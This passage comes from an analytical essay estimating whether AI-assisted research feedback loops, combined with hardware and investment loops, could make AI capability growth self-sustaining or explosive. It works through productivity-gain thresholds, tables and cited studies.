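The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. If a laboratory adopts a model that scores one point higher and its research productivity rises by 15%, its algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient than they would have been. That adds roughly one more point, and the process repeats. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

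Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain in research productivity per point by comparing models from two different years. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. If AI has since made research four times as productive, the gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or about 9%.

At 9% (8.7% before rounding), each point of improvement eventually brings another 0.56 points, which bring 0.32, and so on, for a total of 2.3 points including the first. So even a loop below the threshold more than doubles the effect of an improvement from outside it, such as a larger training run.

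While the strength of the loop stays constant and below 1, capability's growth rate is still proportional to that of the outside inputs, so if hardware and staff grow half as fast, capability eventually does too. If the strength were above 1, capability would accelerate even on constant hardware, and hardware growth would no longer determine how fast capability grows.

### How firm are the 15% and the 9%?

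The 9% per point is probably too high as an average. It uses the staff's own estimate of a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely exaggerated. That estimate also concerns human labour, which is only part of research. If labour has a third of the weight and everything else stays the same, the gain falls to about 3% per point. The calculation also mixes two models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

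But the average may understate the recent gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points raised productivity by 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing.

They also describe a way to estimate the gain from spending, which gives much lower values. Older studies of the trade-off between training and running a model imply that one index point is worth about the same as 15% to 30% more agents. Multiplying this by the agents' share of research spending gives the effect on total research effort. If agents take 10% of the budget, the gain is only 1.5% to 3% per point. A laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on agents to reach the threshold. This estimate isn't reliable either, because the trade-off comes from two separate studies of different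 tasks and older models.

The threshold changes with the return to research. The table uses the values from the section on training algorithms, assuming that research effort triples every year. The last two columns give the loop's strength, which must exceed 1.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain per point needed | Strength of loop at 9% | Strength of loop at 3% |
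|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 2.1-fold | 0.68 | 23% | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.39 |

At 9%, the loop would already sustain itself if efficiency grows tenfold per year, which is Epoch's best guess. At the more cautious 3%, it stays far below the threshold in every row. Naam concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. The 3% figure with a return of 1 gives a factor of about 5, at the lower end of that range.

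The 6.5 points are the best-measured of the three terms, but they come from differences in training compute. Better algorithms may add fewer points when hardware stays constant, because their past gains depended so much on scale.

In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

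The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason that link could strengthen suddenly. According to Noahpinion, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved from unreliable arithmetic to major open problems in about three years. Both fields have results that a computer can check. Patel estimates that agents already work about ten times as fast as people and, because they can run around the clock, could each do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. Faster agents would still have to wait for their experiments to run.

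The NanoGPT speedrun is the best test of how much extra computing for agents helps. An agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human work kept producing gains. The result comes from a single run on a narrow task, but it is direct evidence that buying more agent labour can stop helping long before there are no more improvements to find.

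Cunningham and colleagues warn that such uneven abilities could produce short bursts of growth. By Amdahl's law, if agents can improve only one of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, efficiency at most doubles. For the same reason, rapid progress on research tasks with easily checked answers need not bring equally rapid progress elsewhere.

### Adding hardware research and investment

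*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two loops to the software loop. Better AI can improve research in other fields, including hardware, which in turn helps software research. Better AI also raises economic output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

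Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can do so together. Suppose that making software 1% better raises the rate of new advances by 0.6% in software and 0.5% in hardware, and that making hardware 1% better raises it by 0.6% in hardware and 0.5% in software. If only software improved, its percentage growth would slow down, because each 1% improvement would raise the rate of advances by less than 1%. But if both improve by 1%, the rate of advances rises by 1.1% in each field, so percentage growth speeds up in both.

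In one simple simulation, calibrated to recent AI progress, explosive growth leads to a singularity within six years. Singularity here means that the equations give infinite values at a finite date, as in Solomonoff's model. The simulation assumes that AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The result also depends on higher output flowing back into research.

Cunningham and colleagues' equations allow a rough check on how much the loop through money could contribute. In them, "output" is a single company's revenue, and its spending on compute is assumed to rise at the same rate. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, revenue would have to rise by about 7% per index point for the revenue from better models to fund the rest through larger training runs. Revenue at AI companies has tripled every year or so while the index has risen by about 15 points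 a year, so revenue has also risen by about 7% per point.

The calculation may overstate the evidence that the acceleration is already self-sustaining, because it credits better models with all the growth in revenue. Companies would have sold more of the same model anyway as customers learned to use it, and much of their spending comes from investors. If the software loop has a strength of only 0.19, revenue would have to rise by about 12% per point. The check mainly shows how much the result depends on the loop through money.

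Full automation of software research is the strongest assumption in the simulation. In August 2026 Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured, and the last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest. Davidson and colleagues argue that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances quickly enough, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't establish that laboratories will automate research that quickly.

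The wider economy has also responded slowly. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise their output by 0.8% over the next three. Two years of AI revenue growth can't offset this slow response if research eventually needs a noticeable share of the whole economy's output.

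Hardware research and investment also depend on factories, power stations and data centres, which agents can't build by writing code. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
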